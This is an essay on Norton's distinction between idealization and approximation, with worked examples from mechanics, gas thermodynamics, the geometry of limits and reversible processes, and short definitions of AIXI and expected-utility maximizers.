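# Benign and impossible idealizations in science, and which of the two AIXI and perfect expected-utility maximizers are

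## Idealization, approximation and the kinds of impossibility

An idealization in science is a deliberate simplification of a real system, often one its users know to be false. Physicists calculate how a block slides on a plane without friction, and biologists model populations with infinitely many members, though no such planes or populations exist. Scientists in almost every field rely on idealizations, and philosophers of science ask when a conclusion about an imaginary system also holds for a real one.

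The question also arises for imaginary reasoners. Economists predict markets by supposing that people choose rationally, and some decision theorists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers describe agents that are certain of every logical truth. Neither a frictionless plane nor such an agent exists, so if calculations about the plane deserve trust and calculations about the agent perhaps do not, the reason must be something other than that they are unreal.

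### Norton's distinction

In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes two practices that often go by the same name. Both begin with a target system, the real thing that somebody wants to describe. An approximation, in Norton's usage, is an inexact description of the target, made up only of statements. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe some aspects of the target.

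Approximations and idealizations differ in what they refer to. A physicist who offers an approximation describes the target system slightly inaccurately, while one who offers an idealization describes a second system, perhaps exactly, and claims that the target resembles it in certain respects. Norton likens idealizations to Plato's ideal forms, whose properties inexactly describe the imperfect things of ordinary experience.

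Norton allows the second system to be another physical object, a mathematical object, a fiction, or even a part of the target itself. Whether it works as an idealization depends on the property being studied. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in studying how blocks stack, but not how they float. Norton sets no fixed limit on error, since ten per cent may count as a good fit in one setting and a gross mismatch in another. He asks only that the same standard apply to approximations and idealizations of the same target.

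His first example is a body of unit mass that falls through a thin medium such as air. Gravity adds speed at the rate g, and the medium takes speed away in proportion to the speed v that the body already has, with a friction coefficient k:

dv/dt = g − kv

For a body that starts from rest, the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where the series on the right comes from expanding the exponential. When k is small and the fall has only just begun, the first term is nearly the whole of the answer, so one may write v = gt. Suppose that g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.01 per second. After one second the exact speed is 9.75 metres per second and gt gives 9.8, which is half a per cent too high. After ten seconds the error has grown to about five per cent. Much later the formula is useless, because the real body levels off at g/k, or 980 metres per second,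 while gt keeps rising.

So far, v = gt is an approximation, an inexact description of the body falling through air. An idealization introduces a second body of the same mass, falling under the same gravity in a vacuum. The same formula now refers to this second body, which obeys it exactly, and the second body's behaviour inexactly describes the first body's fall.

We can check that the physicist has classified the second body correctly. In a series of ever thinner media, with k approaching zero, the speed at any fixed moment after release approaches gt. Setting k to zero in the original equation leaves dv/dt = g, whose solution is also gt, so the body in the vacuum has exactly the speed that the others approach. This agreement holds only for speed at a fixed moment. In any medium, however thin, a falling body tends toward a final speed of g/k, while in the vacuum it keeps accelerating.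 The body in the vacuum therefore closely matches the early part of a fall through a thin medium, but not the end of a long one.

Norton's second example goes wrong. A colony of bacteria under favourable conditions doubles in each unit of time, and biologists describe its size by an exponential law,

n(t) = n(0) e^(ct)

with c a constant. The law is inexact, because a colony contains a whole number of bacteria and the right-hand side is almost never a whole number. The larger the colony, the less this matters. If rounding were the only fault, the law could be off by half a bacterium, which is five per cent of a colony of ten and a negligible fraction of a colony of a million. As an approximation, then, the law improves without limit as n grows.

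An infinite colony cannot serve as an idealization that the law usefully describes, because it has no definite growth rate. This is so even though the idea of infinitely many bacteria is not contradictory. If n is infinite at the start, it is infinite at every later time, and the law reduces to "infinity = infinity". That equation holds whatever the value of c, so it contains no information about how fast the colony doubles, which is what the law is for.

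Norton calls the step from approximation to idealization promotion, and the reverse step demotion. Demotion always works, because an idealization provides a statement that is exactly true of the imaginary system and inexactly true of the real one, and one can keep the statement and discard the system. Promotion is harder, because one has to place the target in a series of systems (thinner and thinner media, larger and larger colonies) and find a further system that the series approaches.

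A limit property is the value that some property approaches along the series, and it can be found by mathematics alone. A limit system is the system that the series itself approaches. Promotion fails when the series has no limit system. For example, the ratio of surface to volume approaches zero as spheres grow, but there is no infinitely large sphere to have that ratio. Promotion also fails when the limit system has unsuitable properties, as with the bacteria. A companion paper by Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, adds the minimum condition that an idealizing system, even if fictitious, must have a consistent description.

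### Other ways of using the words

Most philosophers use "idealization" more loosely. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), took it to mean intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories, and found little sign that thirty years of literature were converging on a common account. In this sense, dropping the terms in k and imagining a vacuum are both idealizations.

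Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) offers an older classification. It treats idealization as deliberately simplifying something complicated to understand at least part of it. According to Bakshi's seminar handout on the paper, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022), McMullin mainly distinguishes construct idealization, in which scientists simplify the model, from causal idealization, in which they simplify the situation itself, in an experiment or in thought, to study one cause apart from the rest. Galileo did the latter when he looked for falling bodies that met as little resistance as possible. Construct idealization is formal when scientists simplify or omit features they know to be relevant, and material when they leave features unspecified for later research to fill in.

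McMullin tests such a model by de-idealizing it, which means putting back what the idealization left out and checking whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, illustrate this with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity although the electron moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. His theory predicted fine details of the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it reduces to Bohr's when the electron is slow. This is some reason to think that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity.

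Weisberg distinguished three kinds of idealization by what scientists want from them (summarized in Rohwer and Rice 2013, *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*). Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, and he thinks scientists should remove it once their methods allow. Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to a phenomenon, and he sees no reason ever to remove it. In multiple-models idealization, scientists work with several incompatible models at once, as the US National Weather Service does when it forecasts from three models.

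Rohwer and Rice think that a fourth kind of idealization is missing. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which models animals contesting a resource that raises fitness by V, at the risk of an injury that lowers it by C, where C is larger than V. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and Doves retreat from a fight. The model describes no actual species. It is meant to show that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in combat at all, and adding realistic detail would not serve that purpose better. The model also assumes an infinite population, but this causes fewer problems than it did in the bacteria example. Hawks and Doves do equally well when a fraction V/C of the population are Hawks, and that fraction can stay finite even when the number of animals is infinite.

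Philosophers disagree about how far de-idealization has to go. Weisberg read McMullin as aiming at a complete representation of the target. Luo and Chua answer that nobody has a complete representation of anything, and that McMullin spoke of adding the complexities back gradually. On their reading, partial de-idealization can justify a model within a limited range of conditions. Their standard seems more useful, since the stricter one would have left Bohr's model without any justification in the 1920s, when nobody knew what was inside a proton.

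Norton's distinction between idealization and approximation cuts across these classifications. Bakshi asks whether all Galilean idealizations are idealizations in Norton's sense or whether some are approximations, and the example of the falling body suggests that there are some of each. Deleting the terms in k and imagining a vacuum simplify the same problem for the same reason, but only imagining a vacuum introduces a new system. It can therefore go wrong in a way that deleting the terms cannot, because the new system may differ from what its author supposes.

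### What "cannot exist" can mean

Using Norton's terms, we can call an idealization benign if it is a limit system that can be described consistently and has the limit properties people use it for, even if no real system ever reaches it. An impossible idealization is a supposed limit system that cannot exist. Norton would say that it has only limit properties, and would therefore class it as an approximation. But people say that something "cannot exist" for at least four reasons, and these have different consequences.

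When people call an idealization impossible, they sometimes mean that nobody has ever built it. A perfect vacuum is an example. The lecture text *Idealisation* describes a NASA test chamber that still holds about two grams of air after pumping, enough to disturb a falling feather slightly. A comparable room on the Moon would hold about a hundredth of a microgram. Engineers keep getting closer to a perfect vacuum without reaching it, and the remaining air is no objection to using v = gt for falling objects.

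A stronger reason that something cannot exist is that physical law rules it out, or that there isn't enough matter or time for it. Newton's first law describes bodies on which no force acts, but gravity acts on every body. The simplest form of Bohr's model of the atom keeps the nucleus at rest, as if it had infinite mass, which nothing has. Bohr still used the model to calculate the Rydberg constant, which governs the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and his value was close to the measured one. There is too little matter to write out a table of every possible chess game, since it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, but the rules of chess still determine what the table would contain.

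Neither of these reasons spoils an idealization by itself. Norton's characterization allows fictitious systems, and a fiction may break the laws of nature as long as its description is consistent and it has the properties its users need. But a physical impossibility becomes a contradiction when the theory meant to describe the system depends on the law that the system breaks. For example, thermodynamics textbooks describe a reversible transfer of heat, in which heat passes between two bodies at the same temperature. In thermodynamics, heat passes only when the temperatures differ, so Norton argues that anyone who keeps that rule has described no process at all.

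The third reason is that no computer program could do what the system does. Take the function that assigns 1 to every program that eventually stops and 0 to every program that runs forever. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no program gives the right value in every case. The function is still well defined, because each program either stops or does not. An uncomputable system can therefore have a consistent description, unlike the reversible transfer of heat. If programs could simulate every physical process, physical law would also rule out an uncomputable system. Whether such a system is a benign idealization depends on whether systems that do run on computers approach it, and in which of their properties.

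Finally, the description may contradict itself. "The largest whole number" describes nothing, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Such an object cannot exist even in fiction, so any property assigned to it belongs to no system, though it may still be a limit property of the series that suggested the object. Self-contradiction is the only kind of impossibility that rules out an idealization whatever its purpose. Consistency alone guarantees little, however, as the infinite colony of bacteria shows.

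AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a theoretical learning agent that considers every environment in a very large class, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition is precise, but no program can compute its choices. A perfect expected-utility maximizer assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and always chooses an option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Decision theorists derive this rule from axioms about rational preference. The usual requirement that the agent's probabilities be coherent makes it logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth, including those not yet proved.

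## Frictionless planes and ideal gases, whose limits real systems approach

A block sliding down a slope is about the simplest example of an imaginary system that gives trustworthy answers about real ones. The formula Galileo published in 1638 for motion down an inclined plane leaves out friction. We can see how much the omission matters by adding friction and then reducing it.

### Sliding and rolling

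Gravity pulls a block of mass m down a slope of angle θ with a force mg sin θ, and presses it against the slope with a force mg cos θ. Friction opposes the sliding. Its strength is the pressing force multiplied by a coefficient μ, which depends on the two surfaces. Dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration:

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

On a 30-degree slope, with g at 9.81 metres per second squared, a block accelerates at 4.06 metres per second squared when the coefficient of friction μ is 0.1, at 4.82 when μ is 0.01 and at 4.90 when μ is 0.001. Each tenfold cut in friction brings the acceleration ten times closer to its limit of 4.905. A block on a frictionless plane accelerates at exactly 4.905, so the limit system has the limit property.

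The size of the error depends on the slope as well as the surface. Friction reduces the block's acceleration by a fraction μ/tan θ of its frictionless value. With μ at 0.01, this is 1.7 per cent on a slope of 30 degrees, but 11 per cent on a slope of 5 degrees. If tan θ is smaller than μ, a block that starts at rest does not slide (assuming that the same coefficient governs starting and sliding). The frictionless formula therefore wrongly predicts motion on gentle enough slopes for any surface with some friction.

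Galileo's own experiments used balls, and his balls rolled. A ball on a slope rolls only because friction at the point of contact turns it. A solid ball of radius r has a moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun faster) of (2/5)mr². Writing f for the force of friction, its motion down the slope and its rotation obey

ma = mg sin θ − f

fr = (2/5)mr² × (a/r)

where a/r is the rate at which the spin must grow if the ball is not to slip. Solving the two equations together gives a = (5/7)g sin θ, or 3.50 metres per second squared at 30 degrees. It also gives the friction that rolling requires, f = (2/7)mg sin θ. The surface can supply at most μmg cos θ, so the ball rolls without slipping only if μ is at least (2/7)tan θ, which is about 0.165 on this slope. On a more slippery surface the ball slides while it spins, and its centre accelerates exactly as the block does.

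| Friction coefficient μ | Block (m/s²) | Solid ball (m/s²) | What the ball does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 3.50 | rolls |
| 0.2 | 3.21 | 3.50 | rolls |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 4.06 | slips and spins |
| 0.01 | 4.82 | 4.82 | slips, spins slowly |
| 0 | 4.905 | 4.905 | slides without spinning |

The frictionless value for the ball's acceleration is 40 per cent too high, but someone who polished the slope until μ fell from 0.5 to 0.2 would see no change in the acceleration and might conclude that friction hardly mattered. The frictionless plane is a good limit system for balls on very slippery slopes, but Galileo's slopes were not that slippery. A better idealization for his balls is one that rolls without slipping and loses no energy.

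Even so, the distance a rolling ball covers from rest grows with the square of the time, as it would on a frictionless plane, because the factor 5/7 does not change during the descent. The frictionless plane is therefore a benign idealization for working out how a rolling ball's distance depends on time, but a poor one for working out how long the descent takes.

### The ideal gas

An ideal gas consists of particles that take up no room and exert no forces on one another. It obeys the law

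PV = nRT

where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T absolute temperature and R a constant. Physicists measure a real gas's departure from this law by the compressibility factor, Z = PV/nRT, which is exactly 1 for an ideal gas. For a real gas they expand Z in powers of the density ρ = n/V:

Z = 1 + B(T)ρ + C(T)ρ² + …

This is the virial expansion. The coefficient B reflects forces between pairs of molecules, and C reflects the additional effects of groups of three. As the density falls, every term after the 1 approaches zero.

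Span, Lemmon and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Equation of State for the Thermodynamic Properties of Nitrogen*, fitted an equation to measurements of nitrogen and tabulated the resulting densities. They put the uncertainty at 0.02 per cent or less for pressures below 30 megapascals (atmospheric pressure is about 0.1). Their densities give the following values of Z:

| Temperature (K) | Pressure (MPa) | Density (mol/dm³) | Z |
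|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.0401 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1227 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2506 | 0.960 |
| 100 | 0.778 | 1.141 | 0.820 |

For nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law is off by 0.02 per cent, about twice the uncertainty of the data in that range. At 100 kelvin it is off by 2 per cent, and doubling the pressure doubles the error, as the first correction term implies. The value of Z at 0.1 megapascals puts that term's coefficient, B, at about −0.160 cubic decimetres per mole. With this value, the first correction predicts a Z of 0.817 at 0.778 megapascals, where the tabulated density gives 0.820. A single measurement of nearly ideal nitrogen therefore closely predicts the 18 per cent error in nitrogen that is far from ideal.

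The van der Waals equation offers a rough account of where B comes from:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another and b how much room they take up. Expanding the equation at low density gives B = b − a/RT. Attraction lowers the pressure and molecular size raises it, so the two errors in the ideal gas law have opposite signs. For nitrogen they cancel at about 327 kelvin. This is partly why the law does so well at 300 kelvin, where B is about thirty-five times smaller than at 100. Close agreement in one quantity can therefore make a real gas seem closer to ideal than it is.

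Luo and Chua treat the ideal gas as the limit of van der Waals gases as a, which measures the attraction between molecules, and b, which measures their size, approach zero. Experimenters can't reduce a and b in nitrogen, because they are properties of its molecules, but they can reduce its density. In the van der Waals equation, Z depends on a and b only through the products aρ and bρ, so at a given temperature, halving the density has the same effect on Z as halving both a and b. Experimenters can therefore use low-density nitrogen to learn how a gas would behave if its molecules were smaller and attracted each other less.

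The ideal gas lacks other properties of real gases altogether. It never condenses, because its law allows only one density at any given temperature and pressure. According to Span and colleagues, nitrogen at 100 kelvin and 0.778 megapascals can exist as vapour at 1.14 moles per cubic decimetre alongside liquid at 24.6. The ideal gas law gives 0.94, which is tolerable for the vapour but too low by a factor of 26 for the liquid. The van der Waals equation predicts a transition between liquid and vapour, although its numbers are inaccurate.

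A less familiar error in the ideal gas model persists even for very thin gases. When a gas passes through a narrow valve to a region of lower pressure, without exchanging heat with its surroundings, an ideal gas keeps its temperature. Nitrogen at 250 kelvin cools, because its molecules attract one another and it takes energy to pull them apart. The energies tabulated by Span and colleagues imply that a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 megapascals cools it by about 0.3 kelvin, or 3 kelvin per megapascal. At lower pressures this rate levels off above zero, so the nitrogen's rate of cooling does not approach that of an ideal gas, even though its Z does.

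### What makes these cases benign

The sliding block and the thin gas have four things in common. Experimenters can reduce a quantity, friction or density, that varies among real systems. As that quantity falls to zero, the property under study changes continuously. The idealized system at the limit can be described consistently, and its value for the property is the one that real systems approach. Physicists also know roughly how large the error is when they apply the idealization to real systems.

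When a real quantity can be varied, an idealization can be tested against evidence that does not depend on it. One can polish a slope or thin out a gas and check whether the measurements move toward the predicted limit. *Unlocking Limits* uses the term "limit key" for a rule for inferring a feature of the target from a feature of the model that is its limit. For the block, the conclusion would be that its acceleration is below 4.905 metres per second squared by an amount proportional to μ, not that it equals 4.905.

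Continuity can fail even when the quantity is easy to vary. A block sliding along a level surface at one metre per second stops after 5 metres if the coefficient of friction μ is 0.01, and after 51 metres if μ is 0.001. Every real surface eventually stops the block, but a frictionless one never does. The distance covered in the first second changes smoothly as friction disappears, while whether the block ever stops changes only when friction reaches zero. Luo and Chua mention a case from cosmology. Reducing the cosmological constant to zero appears to turn a uniformly curved spacetime into a flat one, but the energy jumps, so the energy of the curved spacetimes does not converge to that of the flat one.

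The limit system must also exist, at least as a consistent fiction. A frictionless plane does, and so does a gas of points that pass through one another (colliding points are more troublesome). The limit system may even be infinite. Norton gives the example of a capsule, a cylinder of unit radius with a half-sphere at each end. If the cylinder has length a, the capsule's ratio of surface to volume is

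(2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3)

The ratio of surface area to volume is 2.12 for a length of 10 and 2.01 for a length of 100, and it approaches 2 as the length grows. The capsules approach an infinitely long cylinder. Its surface area and volume are both infinite, so Norton defines their ratio as the limit for ever longer finite pieces of the cylinder, which is also 2. Although no one could build an infinite cylinder, for this ratio it is as benign an idealization as the frictionless plane.

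Knowing the size of an error matters most to people who want to use the result. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, recall that the philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls an idealization "controllable" when theory indicates in what ways, and how far, its conclusions will diverge from the real system. An error of two per cent may be acceptable when estimating how much nitrogen is in a tank, but it is a hundred times the uncertainty that Span and colleagues claim for their densities, which people use to calibrate instruments.

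A limit system could still be benign without something real to vary and an estimate of the error, but nobody would have grounds to rely on it. The rolling ball shows why both are needed. The frictionless plane is consistent and is the true limit of the series, yet it gives a bad answer for a ball that grips the slope.

### De-idealization and its critics

Adding friction to the plane and a virial correction to the gas are both examples of de-idealization, which the philosopher Leszek Nowak's account treats as the reverse of idealization. In that account, as Knuuttila and Morgan report, scientists make some corrections, then attribute any deviation up to some threshold ε to the remaining factors as a group.

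Knuuttila and Morgan, arguing mainly from economics, think that scientists can rarely get from an idealized model back to the real system by restoring what they left out. Factors that are each too small to matter may matter together. The omitted factors may also depend on one another and on factors already in the model, so that restoring one changes the effects of the rest. A physicist can calculate the drag on a sliding block separately from the friction, but an economist who adds age and family circumstances to a model of how patients value their health has to expect the two to interact.

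Some assumptions also cannot be removed without losing the rest of the model. Economists may believe that people plan and act in sequence, so that markets only tend toward equilibrium. But their data on whole economies are totals collected at wide intervals, so they have to write equations in which everything happens at once. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) makes a related objection to the common view that a model divides into accurate parts and inaccurate parts that distort only what is irrelevant.

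De-idealizing can also bring in new assumptions. In economics, "utility" is an abstract measure of what a good is worth to a person. For use in medicine, health economists replaced it with the quality-adjusted life year, which scores a year of life from 0 for death to 1 for full health. This measure is more concrete, but it treats every step along the scale as equal, and Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that this makes sense near the two ends. They add that many models were simple from the start, so there is no earlier, fuller version to return to.

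Luo and Chua accept much of this, but they defend partial de-idealization, as they did for Bohr's atom. They argue that it is enough to show that the idealized model is close, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to something scientists have independent reason to consider more realistic. The van der Waals equation is also an idealization, because it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. But it matches real gases better than the ideal gas law does, and it shows that the ideal gas law works at low pressure and high temperature.

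Luo and Chua also allow kinds of closeness that involve no shrinking parameter. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry was responsible, but they had no convenient way to relax it slightly. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead proved that singularities arise under general conditions, without assuming symmetry. Their theorems define a singularity differently, by paths through spacetime that end after a finite length. Luo and Chua think the two definitions are similar enough for the theorems to support the older models. Where better theory is lacking, they rely on measurements. If successive refinements of a model bring its predictions steadily closer to a range of measurements, the remaining gap at each stage indicates where that version can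 be used.

This seems right as a description of how physicists justify their models, but the justifications differ in strength. For the gas, theory gives the size of the error at each density. The singularity theorems give reason to believe that singularities do not depend on symmetry, but they do not quantify how far a real black hole departs from a symmetric one. Closeness to a better model also helps only with properties that the better model gets right. If both models share a false assumption, their close agreement is no evidence for it.

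The reply helps least where nobody has a more realistic model to compare with. Knuuttila and Morgan's example is the "economic man" of the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 gave him perfect knowledge and foresight in order to study purely rational behaviour. The obvious way to de-idealize him is to put some ignorance back, but Knight divided ignorance into risk, which a probability distribution can describe, and genuine uncertainty, which it cannot. He later described his economic man as a slot machine, without intelligence or any power of reasoning, since someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. Making him realistic would mean giving him the ability to reason, which Knuuttila and Morgan consider a problem for artificial intelligence rather than for economic forecasting. Knight's model has no parameter like μ that an economist could adjust to add a little reasoning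 and see how much the predictions change.

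## Limits with no matching system at the end

Varying a quantity across a series of systems does not guarantee a usable idealization. Norton shows what can go wrong by letting three solids grow without limit and tracking the ratio of surface area to volume in each.

### Capsule, sphere and ellipsoid

Each solid starts as a sphere of unit radius. Inserting a cylinder between the two halves of the sphere gives the capsule described earlier. The sphere can also grow evenly in every direction, or stretch along one axis into an ellipsoid. In the table below, "size" means the length of the capsule's cylinder, the radius of the sphere, or half the length of the ellipsoid.

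| Size | Capsule | Sphere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.571 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.118 | 0.3 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 0.03 | 2.356 |
| Limit of the ratios | 2 | 0 | 3π/4, about 2.356 |
| Ratio of the limit system | 2 | no such system | 2 |

As before, the capsule's ratio approaches that of the infinite cylinder. For a sphere of radius r, the ratio is 4πr² divided by 4πr³/3, or 3/r, which approaches zero as r grows. There is no infinite sphere to have this ratio, because a sphere consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from any centre. The zero describes the finite spheres as a group, since it is the largest number below all their ratios.

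The ellipsoid does have a limit system. Its equation is

x²/a² + y² + z² = 1

where a is half its length. At any given x, the first term vanishes as a grows, which leaves y² + z² = 1, an infinite cylinder of unit radius. To find the ratio for a long ellipsoid, let u be the fraction of the way from the centre to the tip. The radius there is √(1 − u²), and adding up thin slices from u = −1 to u = 1 gives

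volume = πa ∫(1 − u²) du = 4πa/3

surface ≈ 2πa ∫√(1 − u²) du = π²a

The ratio therefore approaches 3π/4, while the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ellipsoid's ratio gives an answer at least 15 per cent too low, however long the ellipsoid is.

The mismatch arises because the ellipsoid tapers. Halfway from the centre to the tip, its radius is 0.87 times the radius at the centre, however long the ellipsoid is, and thinner parts have more surface for their volume. Lengthening the ellipsoid moves the tapered parts further from the centre, but they remain the same fraction of the whole. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good idealization for the ellipsoid's width near its centre but a bad one for its overall ratio of surface to volume.

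Bouatta and Butterfield (2012), in *On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit*, point out that Norton defines each of his three cases for a single property, so one series can illustrate more than one case. They also summarize him as saying that a case like the ellipsoid yields a poor approximation. The cylinder's value, 2, is a poor approximation for long ellipsoids, but the limit of their ratios, 3π/4, is a very good one. Norton rejects the cylinder as an idealization and keeps 3π/4 as an approximation.

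### Infinitely many particles

Physicists who study matter often let the number of particles, n, go to infinity, and the result depends on what they hold fixed. In the continuum limit, they fix the total volume and the fraction of it that the particles fill. Each particle's diameter, d, must then shrink as n grows, so that nd³ stays constant.

Norton argues that the matter does not end up spread evenly through the volume. Suppose that particles of density 1 fill half the space and the rest is empty. However finely one divides the matter, every point has a density of either 1 or 0, never the one half that an even spread would give. He compares this to halftone printing, which imitates grey with a fine pattern of black ink.

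His example is a chequerboard on a unit square, with cells of side 1/2 at the first stage, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. At stage n, a point is white if the nth binary digits of its two coordinates agree and black if they differ. The point (1/3, 1/3) is white at every stage. The point (1/3, 2/5) has binary coordinates 0.01010101… and 0.01100110…, so its colour repeats the pattern white, white, black, black forever. Some points therefore settle on white or black and others never settle, but no point turns grey.

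In the Boltzmann-Grad limit, physicists shrink the particles faster, keeping nd² constant instead of nd³. They use this limit to derive the Boltzmann equation, which describes how collisions change the distribution of positions and velocities in a dilute gas. The particles are hard spheres, and the volume they fill is proportional to nd³. That is now a constant times d, so the volume falls to zero as the particles shrink. This time there is a limit system, infinitely many points moving through empty space, but it can't be used to work out collisions.

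Predicting how two particles move after they collide requires six numbers, the three velocity components of each particle. Conservation of momentum supplies three equations and conservation of energy a fourth. For smooth spheres, the other two come from their shape, because the spheres push each other only along the line joining their centres. Colliding points have no such line. If two points of equal mass meet head-on at equal speeds, the conservation laws require them to leave in opposite directions at those speeds, but don't determine which directions. The Boltzmann equation is therefore an approximation for gases of very many small spheres, and the gas of points is not an idealization of them.

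### A chain that starts moving by itself

The third example from physics has a limit system with far stranger behaviour. Imagine a row of equal masses joined by equal springs, as a simple model of a crystal. With suitable units, and with xₙ for the displacement of mass n from its resting place, Newton's second law gives

d²xₙ/dt² = (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

If the row is infinite in both directions and every mass starts at rest in its resting place, one solution is that nothing ever moves. Norton constructs another. He rearranges the equation so that the motions of two neighbouring masses determine the motion of the next:

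xₙ₊₁ = d²xₙ/dt² + 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁

He then lets masses 1 and 2 both move according to (1/t)e^(−1/t) after time zero. This function and all its derivatives are zero at time zero, but the function is positive at every later time. The rearranged equation gives the motion of mass 3, then of mass 4 and so on, and the same method works in the other direction. Each motion is a combination of the first two and their derivatives, so every mass starts at rest in its equilibrium position. Every mass also obeys Newton's law at every moment, but the chain still starts moving. The laws and the starting conditions therefore do not determine what the chain will do, and it gains energy although it started with none.

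No finite chain can do this. Suppose the first mass in a chain of N masses with free ends moves in some unknown way f(t).

1. The first mass has a neighbour on one side only, so its equation is f″ = x₂ − f. This determines the second mass's motion, x₂ = f″ + f.
2. The second mass's equation then determines the motion of the third, and so on to the end of the chain.
3. The last mass must obey Newton's law as well, but there is no further mass whose motion we could choose to make it do so. Its equation becomes a condition on f alone.
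4. For a chain of two masses, this condition is f⁗ + 2f″ = 0. Since both masses start at rest in their resting places, f and its first three derivatives are zero at the start, and the only solution is f = 0. A longer chain gives a condition of order 2N, with 2N starting values that are all zero, and again nothing moves.

The same result follows more quickly from conservation of energy. A finite chain's total energy starts at zero and stays there. Neither the kinetic energy of a mass nor the energy stored in a spring can be negative, so each must also stay at zero. In the infinite chain, any finite stretch, however long, can receive energy from the masses beyond it.

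Every finite chain conserves energy and has only one possible future, but the infinite chain has many possible futures and need not conserve energy. According to Norton, the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford found similar behaviour in an infinite system of hard spheres, and excluded it by limiting how far the spheres could move. Norton calls this "a kind of reverse engineering", because physicists choose the restriction to make the infinite system match the finite ones. Lanford used infinite systems to remove the complicating effects of boundaries. Norton replies that boundaries are what stop disturbances from arriving from infinitely far away.

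### How limits depend on the candidates

Lanford's restriction narrows the class of infinite systems he is willing to consider. Whether a series has a limit at all depends on a similar choice. For example, the numbers 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on are all rational (ratios of whole numbers), and their squares approach 2, but no rational number has a square of exactly 2. If p/q did, in lowest terms, then p² would equal 2q², so p and q would both have to be even, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. The series therefore has no limit among the rational numbers, although it has the limit √2 among the real numbers.

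Admitting the real numbers gives the series a limit, but the limit is irrational, so it lacks a property that every member of the series has. The same can happen with shapes. Norton imagines arranging all spheres along a line by their curvature, 1/r², and adding a point at zero. If this point, the supposed "sphere of zero curvature", represents anything, it represents an infinite plane, which has no centre and encloses no volume. Growing spheres thus have no limit among spheres, though they may have one among surfaces in general.

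How the systems grow also matters. If the spheres all pass through one fixed point while their centres recede in a fixed direction, the surface near that point flattens toward a plane. If they share a centre instead, their surfaces move away from every point in space and do not approach any limiting surface.

The chequerboard also has a limit if we define "approach" differently. Norton follows the colour of each point, and many points never settle on one colour. But the share of black within any fixed patch, however small, approaches one half, which is also its value in a uniformly grey square. The grey square is therefore a benign idealization for calculating how much ink a patch contains. It is useless for finding the total length of the edges between black and white, because that length grows without limit as the cells shrink, while a grey square has no such edges. A claim that a series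 has no limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which systems could count as the limit and in what respect the series would have to approach them.

### Reversible processes

In thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, one supposed limit contradicts itself. A heat engine, such as a steam engine, turns part of the heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one into work. Sadi Carnot, who founded the subject in 1824, realized that engines waste least when only small differences in temperature and pressure drive them. Textbooks take this to the limit and describe a reversible process, which has no such differences and could run equally well in either direction.

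Norton's simplest example is heat passing between two bodies. The heat passed, Q, is proportional to the temperature difference ΔT and to the time. The transfer also creates entropy, which here measures how much of the heat's capacity to do work has been lost:

entropy created = QΔT/(T_hot × T_cold)

He keeps the hot body at 10 degrees above absolute zero and makes the temperature difference smaller and smaller, each time allowing long enough for 100 units of heat to pass.

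| Temperature difference | Time | Heat passed | Entropy created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Limit of each column | infinite | 100 | 0 |
| Two bodies at the same temperature | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The limits of the columns describe the impossible transfer mentioned earlier, in which 100 units of heat pass between bodies at the same temperature. Allowing infinite time does not make the transfer possible, because no heat passes in any finite part of that time.

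In *The impossible process*, Norton (2016) states the problem for thermodynamics in general. A system changes only if the forces on it are out of balance, but textbooks describe a reversible process as a series of equilibrium states, in which the forces balance. Norton argues that no departure from equilibrium, however small, can be ignored, because it is what makes the process happen. He is answering the many authors who say that the process is "infinitely slow" or that its departure from equilibrium is too small to matter.

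Norton's solution is to treat "reversible process" as a label for a set of real, irreversible processes. Some run forwards and others backwards, and the set includes processes with driving forces as small as one likes. As these forces shrink, the states in both directions approach the same curve of equilibrium states, and the heat and work approach values that are equal and opposite for the two directions. No process in the set has those limiting values. Norton later found that the physicist Pierre Duhem had given essentially the same account in 1903.

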